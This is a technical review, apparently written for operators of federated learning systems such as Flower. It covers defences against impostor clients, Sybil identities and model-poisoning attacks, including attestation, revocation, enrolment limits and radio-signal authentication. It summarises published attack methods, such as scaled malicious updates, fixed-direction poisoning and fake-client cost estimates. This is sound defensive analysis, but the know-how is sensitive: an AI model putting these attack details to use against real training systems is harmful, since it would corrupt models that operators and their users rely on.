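Many phones already contain suitable hardware, but a cheap sensor or a Raspberry Pi may need an extra chip. Sabo and colleagues write that commercial drone swarms rarely use specialised security hardware because their battery and computing power are limited. Signing a login uses little battery or computing power, so for many fleets the engineering work may be the greater obstacle. For example, Flower's client reads its private key from a file, so an operator would have to adapt it to use a chip.

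A secure chip does not protect against someone who controls the device, because malicious software can use the chip to sign whatever the attacker needs. A captured drone could even sign logins for a computer elsewhere. If a whole device is stolen, its credentials must therefore still be revoked.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, the device proves what software it is running. The secure hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software as it starts. When the client connects, the server sends a random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the fingerprint. The server then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

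This would have stopped the impostor in the test, but only because the sixth Pi could not have signed with Client 2's hardware. The software fingerprint alone would not have helped, since the impostor could have run a genuine copy of the client program.

*Enhancing trust by a Keycloak-Flower integration for federated machine learning* describes a weaker check. Its prototype connects Flower to an identity-management service and compares the client's code with the server's before running it. The comparison can catch outdated or accidentally changed code, but whoever controls the client can fake the result if ordinary software on the client makes the comparison.

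Attestation requires the operator to approve each software update before clients install it. If the operator forgot to approve one, honest clients that installed it would be locked out. Attestation also doesn't check the training data, so a client with approved software can still learn from mislabelled images. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the program after the hardware has taken its fingerprint.

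### Fresh proofs on reconnection

A signed timestamp stops an attacker from recording a login and reusing it much later, but it requires clocks that nearly agree. Flower version 1.18 tolerates a difference of five seconds, according to a reply to stackpilot in *Supernode connection problem*, another thread on Flower's forum. A device whose clock drifts further than that cannot connect.

Timestamps can also be signed in advance. An attacker with brief access to a device could have it sign next week's timestamps and use them then, even if the key never leaves the chip. A random number from the server prevents this because nobody can predict it.

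Neither method would have stopped the impostor in the test, because an impostor with a copied key can sign any timestamp or random number. The server needs proof that the returning client is the one that left. Sabo and colleagues suggest "cryptographic freshness proofs for hardware continuity" as future work but do not design any.

The server could send each client a new secret token after every round and require the latest one when the client reconnects. An attacker who had copied Client 2's key before training began would not have had the token from round 1, so the server would have refused the connection.

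The tokens are small, but lost connections and crashes need special handling. If a client loses its connection before a new token arrives, it still holds the old one, so the server has to accept both for a short time. A client that loses its storage in a crash has to enrol again.

The design fails if the attacker copies both the key and the current token. Even then, the operator may detect the theft, because the server issues a new token once the impostor has used the stolen one, and the real client's next login fails. Operators should treat that failure as a sign that two devices share an identity, and do the same when Flower refuses a second session under a key that is already in use.

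### Revocation and quarantine

Revocation removes a client's key from the server's list. In Flower, it takes effect during a training run and is permanent, so a client that wants to return needs a new key. Revocation would have stopped the impostor immediately, but only if someone had known about the theft. In the test, the server averaged in the first malicious client's update about two minutes after the disconnection.

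If a drone or other device goes missing, the operator can revoke its key immediately. Keys that expire after each mission limit the damage from thefts that nobody notices. Sabo and colleagues warn that with permanent keys, a single theft lets an attacker impersonate the device indefinitely.

The operator should not revoke keys automatically after every disconnection, because an attacker could then permanently remove clients from training by forging a few frames to disconnect each one. Revocation also does not undo updates an impostor has already sent, so the operator should keep earlier versions of the global model to return to.

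The list of approved keys also needs protection, because an attacker who can enrol their own device doesn't need to steal a key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) describes a flaw in the dashboard of NVIDIA FLARE, another federated learning framework, that let an attacker bypass access checks in its user management without logging in.

Quarantine is a milder response than revocation. The server lets a returning client connect but leaves its updates out of the average for a few rounds. Two rounds would have excluded both of the impostor's updates in the test. During quarantine, the server should also withhold the global model and ignore the client's evaluation results. The impostor in the test received the model and took part in an evaluation before it had trained, and false accuracy reports could help hide damage.

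Quarantining returning clients also excludes honest ones. If a client misses one round in 20 because of poor reception, a quarantine of two rounds after each return raises that to three in 20. An attacker can exploit the same rule, since a fraction of a second of forged frames would silence a client for three rounds instead of one. With non-IID data, those absences could reduce accuracy noticeably.

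Quarantine works best when the operator uses the time for another check, such as attestation or a call to whoever has the device. Without that check, an impostor can wait until the quarantine ends. Filtering the impostor's updates afterwards is a separate defence.

### Joining radio logs to training logs

During the attack by Sabo and colleagues, the server's log recorded a failed evaluation, the removal of Client 2 and a new client identifier in the next round. Their claim that the attack is invisible, because it appears to the server only as a client dropping out and coming back, is therefore slightly too strong. But flat batteries and weak signals leave similar traces, so these entries alone would not justify an alarm.

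An operator could use radio logs to distinguish the cases. In Carbajal and Akbarfam's tests, disconnecting the clients took about 4,400 to 5,400 forged frames, a burst that a nearby receiver could easily record. If the server's log then showed the same client dropping out and returning a minute later, the operator would have good reason to quarantine that client.

To join the two logs, the operator needs receivers within range of the clients, synchronised clocks and a record of which hardware address belongs to which client. This is realistic in a factory but not for phones on other people's Wi-Fi. Flower's *Changelog* (2026) lists an option, added in March 2026, to write the server's log to a series of timed files.

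The method looks for forged frames, so it misses an attacker who waits for a client to drop out naturally. It also has to work quickly, because the impostor's first update counted after about two minutes in the test. Comparing the returning device's radio signal with the original device's could provide further evidence.

### Flower's current authentication

Sabo and colleagues tested a version of Flower that read approved client keys from a file. Flower (2025) removed that method in version 1.23, eight months before the study appeared. Operators now register and remove each client's key through a command-line tool, and this method works only with TLS.

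The new system is easier to manage, but it still accepts anyone who can sign with a registered key, so the takeover would probably still work. It might even leave fewer traces, because the server now gives each client an identifier at registration, and an impostor would presumably return under the victim's.

The researchers reported the weakness to Flower's developers before submitting their paper. The release notes for versions 1.33, 1.35 and 1.36, which came out after the study, list no change to how the server treats returning clients. By November 2026, Flower had reached version 1.43. An operator can check any version by copying a test client's key to a second device, disconnecting the client and seeing whether the server admits the second device.

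Flower also does not require registration by default. Since version 1.15, it has checked signatures automatically, which stops one client from posing as another without that client's key. In this mode, however, any client may join with a key of its own.

### False access points and false servers

An attacker can also deceive the client by forcing it off Wi-Fi and luring it onto a copy of its access point that has a stronger signal. This can work if the network is open or the attacker knows its password.

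Enterprise networks should protect clients from false access points, provided each client checks the login server's certificate before sending any credentials. Top10VPN (2024) describes a flaw that lets a false access point skip part of the login when the client does not verify the certificate, and reports that such clients are still common, particularly on Linux, Android and ChromeOS. This setting is therefore worth checking on clients that run on small Linux computers.

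A client on a fake network may also connect to a fake training server. If it accepts that server, it will train whatever model the server sends, including one designed to expose the client's data, and return its update.

In mutual authentication, the client and server verify each other's identity. The client checks the server's certificate, as it already does in standard TLS, and proves its own identity with a certificate or a signed message. If both checks work, a false access point can do little more than interrupt the client's traffic.

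Flower uses TLS to identify the server and the signed timestamp to identify the client. According to OpenFL's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements*, OpenFL gives the server and every client a certificate, so TLS identifies both. According to Flower's release notes, OpenFL is close to being archived, so it may not suit a new project.

Flower's automatic mode can also run without TLS, in which case the client has no certificate to check. According to Flower's guide, the client signs a timestamp, not the update. Without TLS's protection, an attacker between the client and the server might therefore be able to forward a client's valid signature with a different update, without stealing a key.

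The main drawback of mutual authentication is having to maintain certificates, since one that expires unnoticed can disconnect every client. Mutual authentication also fails if clients skip the certificate check, or if someone steals the key that signs the certificates and uses it to impersonate the server. OpenFL's documentation warns that its certificates can be trusted only if that key is kept safe and the signer's certificate is delivered to clients securely.

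## Limiting the number of fake clients

Good authentication makes it hard to impersonate an existing client, but an attacker may not need to if the server lets anyone register a new one. Each fake client gives the attacker another chance to take part in a training round and more influence on the averaged model. Enough fake clients also defeat any defence that assumes most clients are honest.

### Why identities are easy to multiply

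*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies peer-to-peer systems, in which computers share work without a central server. It concludes that without a trusted authority to tie each identity to one real machine, an attacker can always present several identities, except under conditions that large systems cannot realistically meet.

Without such an authority, a computer can tell two strangers apart only by setting them a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

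- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as ρ machines.
- If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.
- If q existing members can vouch for a new one, q attackers can admit as many fakes as they like.
- If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest machine can obtain one identity for every q honest members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers, that makes 100.

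A federated server could act as the trusted authority because every client has to go through it, but it must verify that each identity belongs to a separate device. Flower's server does not do this in its default mode, and a laptop can generate thousands of client keys in minutes.

Some systems depend on an outside authority without their designers thinking much about it. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified machines partly by internet address, which works only while addresses are scarce. Today, a home connection using IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, usually has more addresses than anyone could use, while a mobile operator may put thousands of subscribers behind one address from the older IPv4 scheme. Allowing only one client per address would therefore exclude many honest phones and hardly any attackers.

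### Many identities on one radio

*The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) analysed the same problem for small wireless sensors. A sensor's messages carry an identity number, and an attacker can make up new numbers if nothing ties them to the hardware. One radio can send as only one identity at a time, but it can appear to be many devices at once by switching between identities. It can also use identities one after another, with each leaving the network as the next joins. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that one malicious sensor could contribute many times to the result in a network that combines sensor readings.

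Federated learning has the same weakness, and exploiting it takes less radio skill because the server identifies clients by their logins rather than their radio signals. A laptop with one Wi-Fi connection can log in to the server 100 times with 100 keys, so the server has 100 clients when only one device is connected to the access point. Fake clients can skip the training, so the attacker mainly needs bandwidth. For a model of 109,000 weights, 100 uploads come to about 44 megabytes, which takes 18 seconds to send at 20 megabits per second. If clients reach the server over the internet, the laptop does not have to be near the real clients.

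Enrolment prevents fake clients from joining when the operator chooses the approved keys and gives each device only one. In a factory with seven machines, staff can register seven keys and refuse all others. Newsome and colleagues expected registration to be a good first defence wherever someone manages the network, though it does not stop attackers from using stolen identities.

One early defense gave each sensor in a network a set of secret keys tied to its identity. With 200 keys per sensor, an attacker would have had to capture about 400 sensors to have a 5% chance of being able to create fake identities. Sensors at the time were too weak for public-key signatures, which now do the same job more simply.

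An attacker can also copy a registered device. In *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, Parno (2005) warned that cheap, unshielded sensors are easy to capture and duplicate. The copies share one identity, so Flower's limit of one session per key would admit only one copy at a time.

### How often the server picks a fake client

Suppose 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones have enrolled, and the server draws 50 at random for each round. On average, 50 × 100 / 1,100 ≈ 4.5 of them are fake. The chance of a round without any is

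(1000/1100) × (999/1099) × … × (951/1051) ≈ 0.8%

so the attacker takes part in more than 99% of rounds.

The number of fakes also varies from round to round, which matters if the server discards a fixed number of extreme values. A server that discards the five highest and five lowest values for each weight will still draw six or more fakes in about 30% of rounds. If those fakes all push a weight in the same direction, the server will keep at least one of their values.

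To hold a share s of all identities in a federation with g genuine clients, an attacker needs

m = g · s / (1 − s)

fake ones. With 1,000 genuine clients, a 10% share takes about 111 fakes, a 20% share takes 250 and a half share takes 1,000. Some studies instead divide the number of fakes by the number of genuine clients, so "10% fake clients" can mean 100 fakes or 111.

An attacker would need to add about 940,000 fake clients to the 8.5 million phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model to make up 10% of the total. If each phone contributed once over the 3,000 rounds, and 100 fakes were selected equally often, one of the fakes would have appeared about every 30 rounds. But if the fakes were available all day and honest phones only a tenth of the time, the attacker would need roughly a tenth as many fakes to make up 10% of the clients selected.

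### Claimed dataset size

When the server weights clients by reported dataset size, one fake client can have as much influence as many. If ten clients hold 5,000 samples each and a fake client claims 50,000, the fake client gets half the weight. If it claims 450,000, it gets 90%.

A cap of 5,000 samples would reduce the newcomer's share to one eleventh, or about 9%. But the attacker could regain half the total weight by enrolling nine more fakes, each claiming 5,000 samples. A cap limits only the weight of each identity, so it helps only if something else limits the number of identities.

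The cap also reduces the influence of honest clients with a lot of data. A hospital with 50,000 records would count for no more than a clinic with 5,000, and the model might get worse at recognising conditions that only the hospital sees. In a small federation, the operator could instead agree on a dataset size with each member in advance and check it against published figures, such as the hospital's patient numbers.

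### Damage from fake clients alone

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, showed that fake clients can do serious damage without training data or overheard updates. The attacker picks a useless model, such as one with random weights, and each fake client pushes the global model towards it by sending

λ · (w′ − w)

where w′ is the useless model, w the current global model and λ a scaling factor, set to one million in most tests. If a weight stands at 1.00 and the useless model has 0.20, each fake sends a change of −800,000.

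With 1,000 genuine clients and plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to make the model no more accurate than random guessing. Cao and Gong also tested the trimmed mean, which discards the k highest and k lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 categories, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%. When 100 fake clients instead sent random noise or updates that reversed the model's last change, accuracy fell by at most 4%.

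These losses occurred even though Cao and Gong set k to the exact number of fakes. A small example shows how the attack can still work. Nine honest clients send the values 1 to 9, whose average is 5, and two fakes send 100. With k at two, the server discards the two highest values, which are both fake, and the two lowest, which are the honest values 1 and 2. The average of the remaining values is 6, so the fakes have raised the result even though the server discarded their values.

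Limiting the overall size of each update helped only partly. On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy fell from 85% without an attack to 68% under attack, even with the best size limit and the trimmed mean combined. Stricter limits reduced the damage from fake clients but also restricted honest updates. Sampling only 1% of the clients in each round made little difference because the fake clients' average share of the sample stays the same.

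MPAF often pushes a weight up in one round and down in the next, so much of its effect cancels out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured such reversals in more than 35% of weights per round. Their attack, PoisonedFL, assigns each weight a random direction, up or down, at the start and never changes it. If an attack moves a weight by 0.01 per round, 1,000 rounds in one direction move it by 10, whereas steps in random directions would typically move it by about 0.3.

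The fake clients also adjust the size of their updates. They use the last change in the global model, which every client receives, to estimate what honest updates look like. They also check whether the model has moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out their updates, so they send smaller ones.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server sampled 10% of all clients in each round. Across five datasets and nine server configurations, the attack left the model about as accurate as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 cases. On handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, it raised the model's error rate from 2% to 89%, whereas the MPAF attack raised it to 11%. The attack was weakest on Purchase, where one defence held the error rate to 28%, up from 12%. In tests on small photographs,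 60 fake clients were enough to defeat all but two of the defences.

Fake clients can also waste resources by prolonging training. Operators often stop training when the updates become small or the error stops falling, and an attacker can prevent both. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) calls this training inflation. In the paper's test, five Sybils joined ten honest clients and kept training going for as long as the attacker wanted. A filter designed to remove two attackers did not stop them. In a less obvious version, the Sybils gradually reduced their interference and let training finish late.

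Setting a fixed maximum number of rounds is an easy remedy, but the model may still be poor when training ends. On battery-powered clients, the limit is useful even without an attacker because every extra round uses energy and airtime.

### Multiplying a compromised client

A compromised client can give fake clients data to train on. In *SCA*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2022) simulated an industrial network of 50 devices, five of which were drawn each round. Each compromised device trained on images with swapped labels and created several virtual clients that did the same. The attackers then averaged their models and all uploaded the average, which was meant to look less unusual.

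When two compromised devices each added five Sybils, their share of the clients drawn rose from 3% to 22%. When five devices did the same, their share rose from 11% to 27%. An even draw would have given them 40%, because 30 of the 75 identities were malicious, so the simulated server may not have drawn evenly. In one test on small photographs, five devices with seven Sybils each lowered overall accuracy about as much as 20 compromised devices without Sybils.

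Uploading the same model from every identity is risky for the attacker because defences such as Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold give less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the Sybils manufactured training images instead. To make a model read the digit 1 as a 7, the attack works in three steps:

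1. The compromised clients train a model on data in which they have relabelled every 1 as a 7. This is the target model.
2. They take real, correctly labelled 7s and adjust the pixels until training on them would push the global model towards the target.
3. The Sybils train on these altered images in the normal way and upload the results.

With very uneven data, the attack succeeded on 92% of targeted handwritten digits, 80% of targeted clothing images and 64% of targeted photographs. The Sybils follow the training procedure exactly, so attestation would not detect them.

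The tests favoured the attacker, however. It had compromised 20 of the 50 real clients and added 100 Sybils, so it controlled 80% of the identities. An attacker with 40% of the real devices may not need fake ones. The attack was less successful when the attacker controlled fewer real devices, partly because it had less data to build the target model.

### What fake and compromised clients cost

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the prices of compromised and fake clients. They assumed that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one such device in 100 runs the app being attacked. Under these assumptions, a compromised client with real data costs $100 and a fake client costs $1.

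The study also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few clients and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients then use the generated images to design their updates. The table shows results for classifying small photographs into ten classes, with 1,000 clients before the attacker added fake ones. In each case, the attacker controlled 20% of all identities, and the server took the median of the clients' values for each weight.

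| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so a single compromised client brought the attack close to its full effect, and the attacker needed little else besides the fake clients. The compromised client had only one picture of an airplane and none for three of the ten classes. The accuracy figures are the highest the model reached in any round, so the final models may have been worse.

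With a 10% share and a limit on the size of updates, the gap was smaller. Fake clients alone reduced accuracy to 52.5% for $112. One compromised client with 110 fake clients reduced it to 49.5% for $111, and 100 compromised clients reduced it to 41.7% for $10,000.

These prices are rough assumptions. Phone emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, could make fakes even cheaper, and Cao and Gong note that one machine can run several at once. A popular app might be on far more than 1% of hijacked phones, which would make compromised clients cheaper too. Neither price includes the cost of enrolment, which the operator can influence. If each new identity cost $10 to enrol, the 251 fakes would cost about $2,500 more, but the price of the 200 compromised clients wouldn't change because they have already enrolled.

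The realistic threat therefore depends on who can join. In an open app without device checks, fake clients are the obvious choice for an attacker. On a large phone platform that checks devices, an attacker is more likely to have a small number of compromised phones. Cao and Gong give 0.01% as an example of a realistic share, or 850 of Google's 8.5 million. When the members are hospitals or companies, they know each other, so an invented one would stand out. *XFED* (2026) adds that such organisations monitor their systems, so an attacker is unlikely to be able to compromise many of them at once. One compromised member is a more plausible threat.

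### Ways to make identities scarce

Screening updates cannot fully replace limits on enrolment. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test of a defence that used the median update size as its limit. When 15 Sybils joined ten honest clients, the median-sized update came from a Sybil, and the model's average score fell to 0.435, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

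Certification has long been the standard defence against fake clients. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covered 90 papers, about half of which either proposed certification or offered no solution. The alternatives are easier to deploy in an open system, but each excludes some honest clients, and an attacker can still get around it.

| Method | Whom it shuts out or disadvantages | How an attacker can get round it |
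|---|---|---|
| SIM or phone number | Wi-Fi-only devices and most sensors | Buy SIM cards or rent numbers in bulk |
| Operator-issued certificate | Devices the operator has never handled | Steal a device, bribe an insider or change the list |
| Hardware attestation | Old, modified or very cheap devices | Use many real devices, or re-enrol one |
| Refundable deposit | Volunteers and people with little money | Pay, and get the money back if nobody notices the attack |
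| Proof of work | Slow and battery-powered devices | Use a faster computer |
| Cap on claimed data size | Clients with a lot of data | Split the claim among several fakes |
| Probation | New clients and those that rarely take part | Behave well until it ends |

**SIM cards and phone numbers.** The server can text a code to each new client and allow one client per number. A fake client, otherwise almost free, then costs as much as a phone number. That price is often low because some sellers rent out numbers just for receiving codes. A SIM card alone doesn't help because it identifies the subscriber to the mobile operator, not to the training server, so one phone with one SIM could still log in as 100 clients.

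Phone numbers also identify people, which is a problem in a system meant to protect privacy. A separate service could check the number and issue an anonymous token that shows the training server only that the client passed.

Certificates from the operator are the best choice for a factory, a vehicle fleet or a group of hospitals, because someone already knows which devices should take part. Certificates limit the number of devices, but one member can still control many of them. A dishonest member could register hundreds if there is no limit per member, so the operator should agree on one with each member.

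Hardware-backed attestation keeps out emulators, which are the cheapest source of fake clients. An attacker can still buy second-hand phones that all pass attestation. At $50 each, 111 phones would cost $5,550.

A genuine phone may also be able to enrol more than once. An attestation scheme may hide a device's identity to protect privacy, so the server can verify that a phone is genuine but not whether it has already enrolled under another name. To detect repeat enrolment, the server needs a lasting marker, such as a hardware-backed record that the device has already joined.

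**Deposits.** If each client had to pay a $20 deposit, an attacker with 111 fake clients would have to put up about $2,200. But the operator can keep the money only if it can show which clients sent poisoned updates, and it may not be able to if the updates are well disguised or secure aggregation hides them. Deposits suit companies that share a valuable model, but few people would pay one to help improve a phone keyboard.

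**Proof of work.** Douceur describes a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking value. The client must find inputs that produce a value ending in a set number of zero bits. Finding a value that ends in twenty zero bits takes about a million attempts on average, but the server can check the answer by computing one hash.

Computing puzzles are a poor fit for radio clients because of Douceur's first limit, that an attacker with more computing power can claim more identities. If a puzzle takes a cheap sensor one minute, a computer 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 of them in that minute. Newsome and colleagues rejected computing tests for sensor networks for this reason. Douceur's second limit is that an attacker can accumulate identities if they aren't all tested at once. If clients solve the puzzle only when they enrol, even one sensor can collect 1,440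 identities in a day. The server would have to test all clients at the same time and keep doing so, which would drain honest clients' batteries.

The server can put new clients on probation, ignoring their updates or giving them less weight until the clients have taken part several times. In the example with 1,100 clients and 50 drawn per round, each client takes part about once in 22 rounds, so a probation of three appearances lasts about 66 rounds. All the fakes can serve it at once, so it delays the attacker but costs little money. Fung and colleagues warn that some Sybils may stay and build up a reputation, while others leave and rejoin so that the server cannot connect their activity. Probation delays Sybils each time they rejoin, but it does not stop those that stay until it ends.

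Probation also fails in very large federations. With millions of phones, most may take part only once, in which case almost every update comes from a client on probation.

A server can limit how many newcomers take part in each round. Suppose each round has 50 places, and clients that enrolled in the last 100 rounds can fill at most five of them. If the server weights all updates equally, a sudden wave of fake clients can contribute no more than 10% of the average during its first 100 rounds. Honest newcomers compete for the same five places, so an attacker could crowd them out. The limit is therefore most useful for giving the operator time to investigate why enrolment has jumped.

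### What operators of large federations do

Operators publish little about how they keep fake clients out, and the clearest descriptions are several years old. In 2019, Google's engineers wrote that phones took part without revealing the user's identity, so the server used Android's remote attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps. In 2024, Mozaffari and colleagues described Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri as properly protected against Sybil attacks and botnets, but they did not test this. They considered federations built on third-party software more vulnerable.

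That assessment still fits Flower in 2026, because operators have to turn on client registration themselves. Once it is on, registration limits fake clients only if someone checks each device before adding its key. An operator who has automated that step can test it by trying to enrol 100 clients from one laptop and counting how many the server accepts.

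## Recognising devices by their radio signals

Physical-layer authentication checks a device's identity by properties of its radio signal, which depend on the device's location and hardware. It can show that a transmission came from the wrong place or the wrong device, or that several identities share one transmitter. It can therefore expose attackers that pass a cryptographic login, such as an impostor with a copied key or a fake client with a valid key of its own.

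### Four properties of a signal

| Property | Physical basis | Equipment needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Distance and obstacles weaken a signal | Ordinary receivers, preferably several | Coarse; the attacker can change its power |
| Channel response | Reflections add up differently at each place | A receiver that reports its channel estimates | Changes when the client moves a few centimetres |
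| Angle of arrival | A signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different time | A receiver with several antennas | An attacker in the same direction looks the same |
| Hardware fingerprint | No two transmitters are built exactly alike | Usually a receiver that records the raw signal | Heat, noise and a change of receiver alter it |

Most receivers already measure signal strength, but an attacker can deceive a single receiver by adjusting its transmission power. Using several receivers makes this harder. Suppose a client's signal arrives at four receivers with strengths of −50, −60, −65 and −70 decibels, and an attacker's arrives with −60, −50, −70 and −65. If the attacker raises its power by 10 decibels, it matches the client at the first receiver, but the other three now measure −40, −60 and −55. To match all four, it would have to move or use a directional antenna.

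The channel response is more detailed. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls and furniture, and the copies strengthen each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. Wi-Fi receivers already estimate this pattern to decode packets. According to *The Mason Test* (2014), two places more than half a wavelength apart, or 6.25 cm for 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi, have unrelated patterns. Transmitting with more power strengthens the whole pattern without changing its shape.

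Hardware fingerprints come from small manufacturing differences in parts such as the power amplifier and the oscillator, which sets the transmitter's frequency. In principle, they stay the same when the device moves. However, *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) explains that a recorded fingerprint mixes the effects of the transmitter, the channel and the receiver.

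### Comparing two measurements

The basic test compares a new measurement with one that the receiver knows to be genuine. Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Fingerprints in the Ether*, applied it to the channel response:

L = (1/σ²) · Σ |H_new − H_stored|²

H_stored is the client's earlier channel response at a given frequency, H_new is the response of the device now claiming to be that client, and σ² is the noise level. The receiver corrects for any overall phase shift, then sums over all measured frequencies. If L exceeds a threshold k, the receiver raises an alarm.

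If the client is genuine and nothing has moved, L contains only noise. It then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per frequency, so the operator can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. An impostor's L also contains the difference between the impostor's channel and the client's. The table applies the formulas to five frequencies and an impostor whose channel adds 30 to L on average.

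| Threshold k | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 5% | 2% |
| 23.2 | 1% | 6% |
| 29.6 | 0.1% | 19% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Only better measurements, such as more frequencies or less noise, can reduce both. Xiao and colleagues simulated an office building in which nothing moved and took measurements at five frequencies across 100 MHz. In several rooms, the test accepted genuine clients 99% of the time and detected more than 95% of impostors.

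### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A server that checks 100 clients in each of 24 rounds a day makes 2,400 checks, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 24 false alarms a day. If the errors are independent, an honest client has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

Real attacks are likely to be much rarer. If an attacker sends one forged upload a day and the test catches 95% of them, only about one alarm in 26 is genuine. An operator who investigates every alarm by hand will probably soon start ignoring them.

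Checking every packet separately would be worse, because with about 300 packets per upload, the same error rate would give 7,200 false alarms a day. The receiver should therefore combine the packets of an upload into one decision.

The server could also wait for alarms in two consecutive rounds. If errors are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every four days, but it lets the first forged update through and lowers the detection rate from 95% to 90%. Errors may not be independent, though. If someone moves a metal cabinet, an honest client could fail every check until the receiver stores a new measurement.

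An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask a client for another proof of identity or to quarantine it, but a poor reason to revoke its key automatically.

### Tests with real radios

Guo, Zhang and Hong (2025), in *Practical Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Scenarios*, used cheap Wi-Fi boards to test the channel response as a way to authenticate devices. One board acted as the access point, and two others, 3 to 36 cm apart, acted as the client and the attacker. The access point moved at 0.25 metres per second through two corridors, an office and an apartment, which has the same effect on the channel as moving the other two together. A neural network compared each new packet with the client's previous one.

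The network outperformed a simple correlation between the two channel responses, with an area under the curve that was 0.06 higher on average (1 is perfect and 0.5 equals guessing). A network trained on simulated channels did about as well as one trained on measurements from the same building, which could save an operator a lot of work.

Choosing a threshold is also difficult. In one corridor, with the attacker 12 cm from the client, catching 95% of the attacker's packets required a threshold of 0.64. Keeping false alarms to 10% required 0.94, so no threshold achieved both. Even a 10% rate would mean 240 false alarms a day in the example above, unless the server combined packets.

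In *Model-Driven Learning-Based Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Wi-Fi Devices*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of boards and the same distances. They first derived the best possible test, which compares how likely the new measurement is if the client sent the signal with how likely it is if the attacker did. The test requires detailed channel statistics, so they built a small neural network that has the same structure as the test and learns the statistics from data. The network beat correlation in all four settings and earlier neural networks in most. The threshold generally needs adjusting when the environment changes.

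Signal strength can also reveal spoofing indoors. *Smoothing and Learning for Movement-Robust RSS-Based Spoofing Detection* (Mir, 2026) uses measurements from 52 transmitter positions on a university campus, recorded by four receivers with four antennas each. The system groups transmissions by the place they seem to come from. A walking client passes through places A, B, C and D in turn, but a client and an impostor transmitting during the same period produce a sequence such as A, D, A, D. Repeated returns to an earlier place therefore suggest an attack.

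| Transmitters | Sequences tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest client, still | 314 | 100% |
| Honest client, moving | 640 | 94.8% |
| Client and attacker, both still | 343 | 100% |
| One still, one moving | 304 | 91.4% |
| Client and attacker, both moving | 78 | 65.4% |

The table gives results for the most accurate of six classifiers. Of the other five, one raised false alarms on 1.9% of honest sequences and missed about 10% of attacks, while another raised them on 4.2% and missed about 7%. Mir assembled the sequences from recordings at fixed positions, so the test only approximates real movement. All the data came from one building. If all 100 clients in the earlier example moved, and the system checked one sequence per upload, a 5.2% error rate would produce about 125 false alarms a day.

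All three experiments tested wireless authentication without federated learning. Studies that combine the two often use federated learning to train the radio model, rather than using radio checks to protect federated learning. *Federated Radio Frequency Fingerprinting with Model Transfer and Adaptation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) trains a fingerprint recogniser this way, and *FedSwitch* (2026) trains a model that identifies the region a transmission came from, tested on simulated vehicle channels. Neither shows how well a radio check protects a training run from impostors, so that has to be inferred from the experiments on wireless authentication in general.

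### Moving clients and the pause between rounds

A federated client may be silent for a long time while it trains, a problem that these experiments largely avoid. In the Wi-Fi tests, the client sent a packet every 0.01 seconds, so the access point moved only 0.25 cm between packets. In the drone experiment by Sabo and colleagues, a round took about 58 seconds. Someone walking at one metre per second covers 6.25 cm in about 0.06 seconds and could be 58 metres away by the next upload.

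A receiver can compare the channel responses of packets within one upload, but if the client is moving, the response from the previous round is useless. In *A Physical-Layer Technique to Enhance Authentication for Mobile Terminals* (2008), Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues proposed using the response saved from one burst of data to authenticate the start of the next. They designed the method for moderate movement.

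Clients could send short messages during training to keep the stored response up to date. A client moving at walking speed would have to send more than 16 messages a second, which would use up battery and airtime. A machine bolted to a factory floor would need to send far fewer, although people and vehicles passing by also change its channel.

*Channel Prediction-Based Physical Layer Authentication under Consecutive Spoofing Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and Hong, 2026) addresses a similar problem. During a long run of forged packets, the stored response becomes outdated, so the receiver may reject the real client when it returns. The proposed system predicts how the client's channel will change and uses the prediction in place of each packet it rejects. It did much better than ordinary correlation in simulations, but predicting the channel a few packets ahead is much easier than predicting it after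 the user has walked for a minute.

Mir's method works without a stored measurement of the client, but only if the client and the impostor transmit during the same period. In the attack by Sabo and colleagues, the impostor connected only after the real client had gone. The receiver would have detected one change of position, just as if the client had moved.

### Ageing hardware and new receivers

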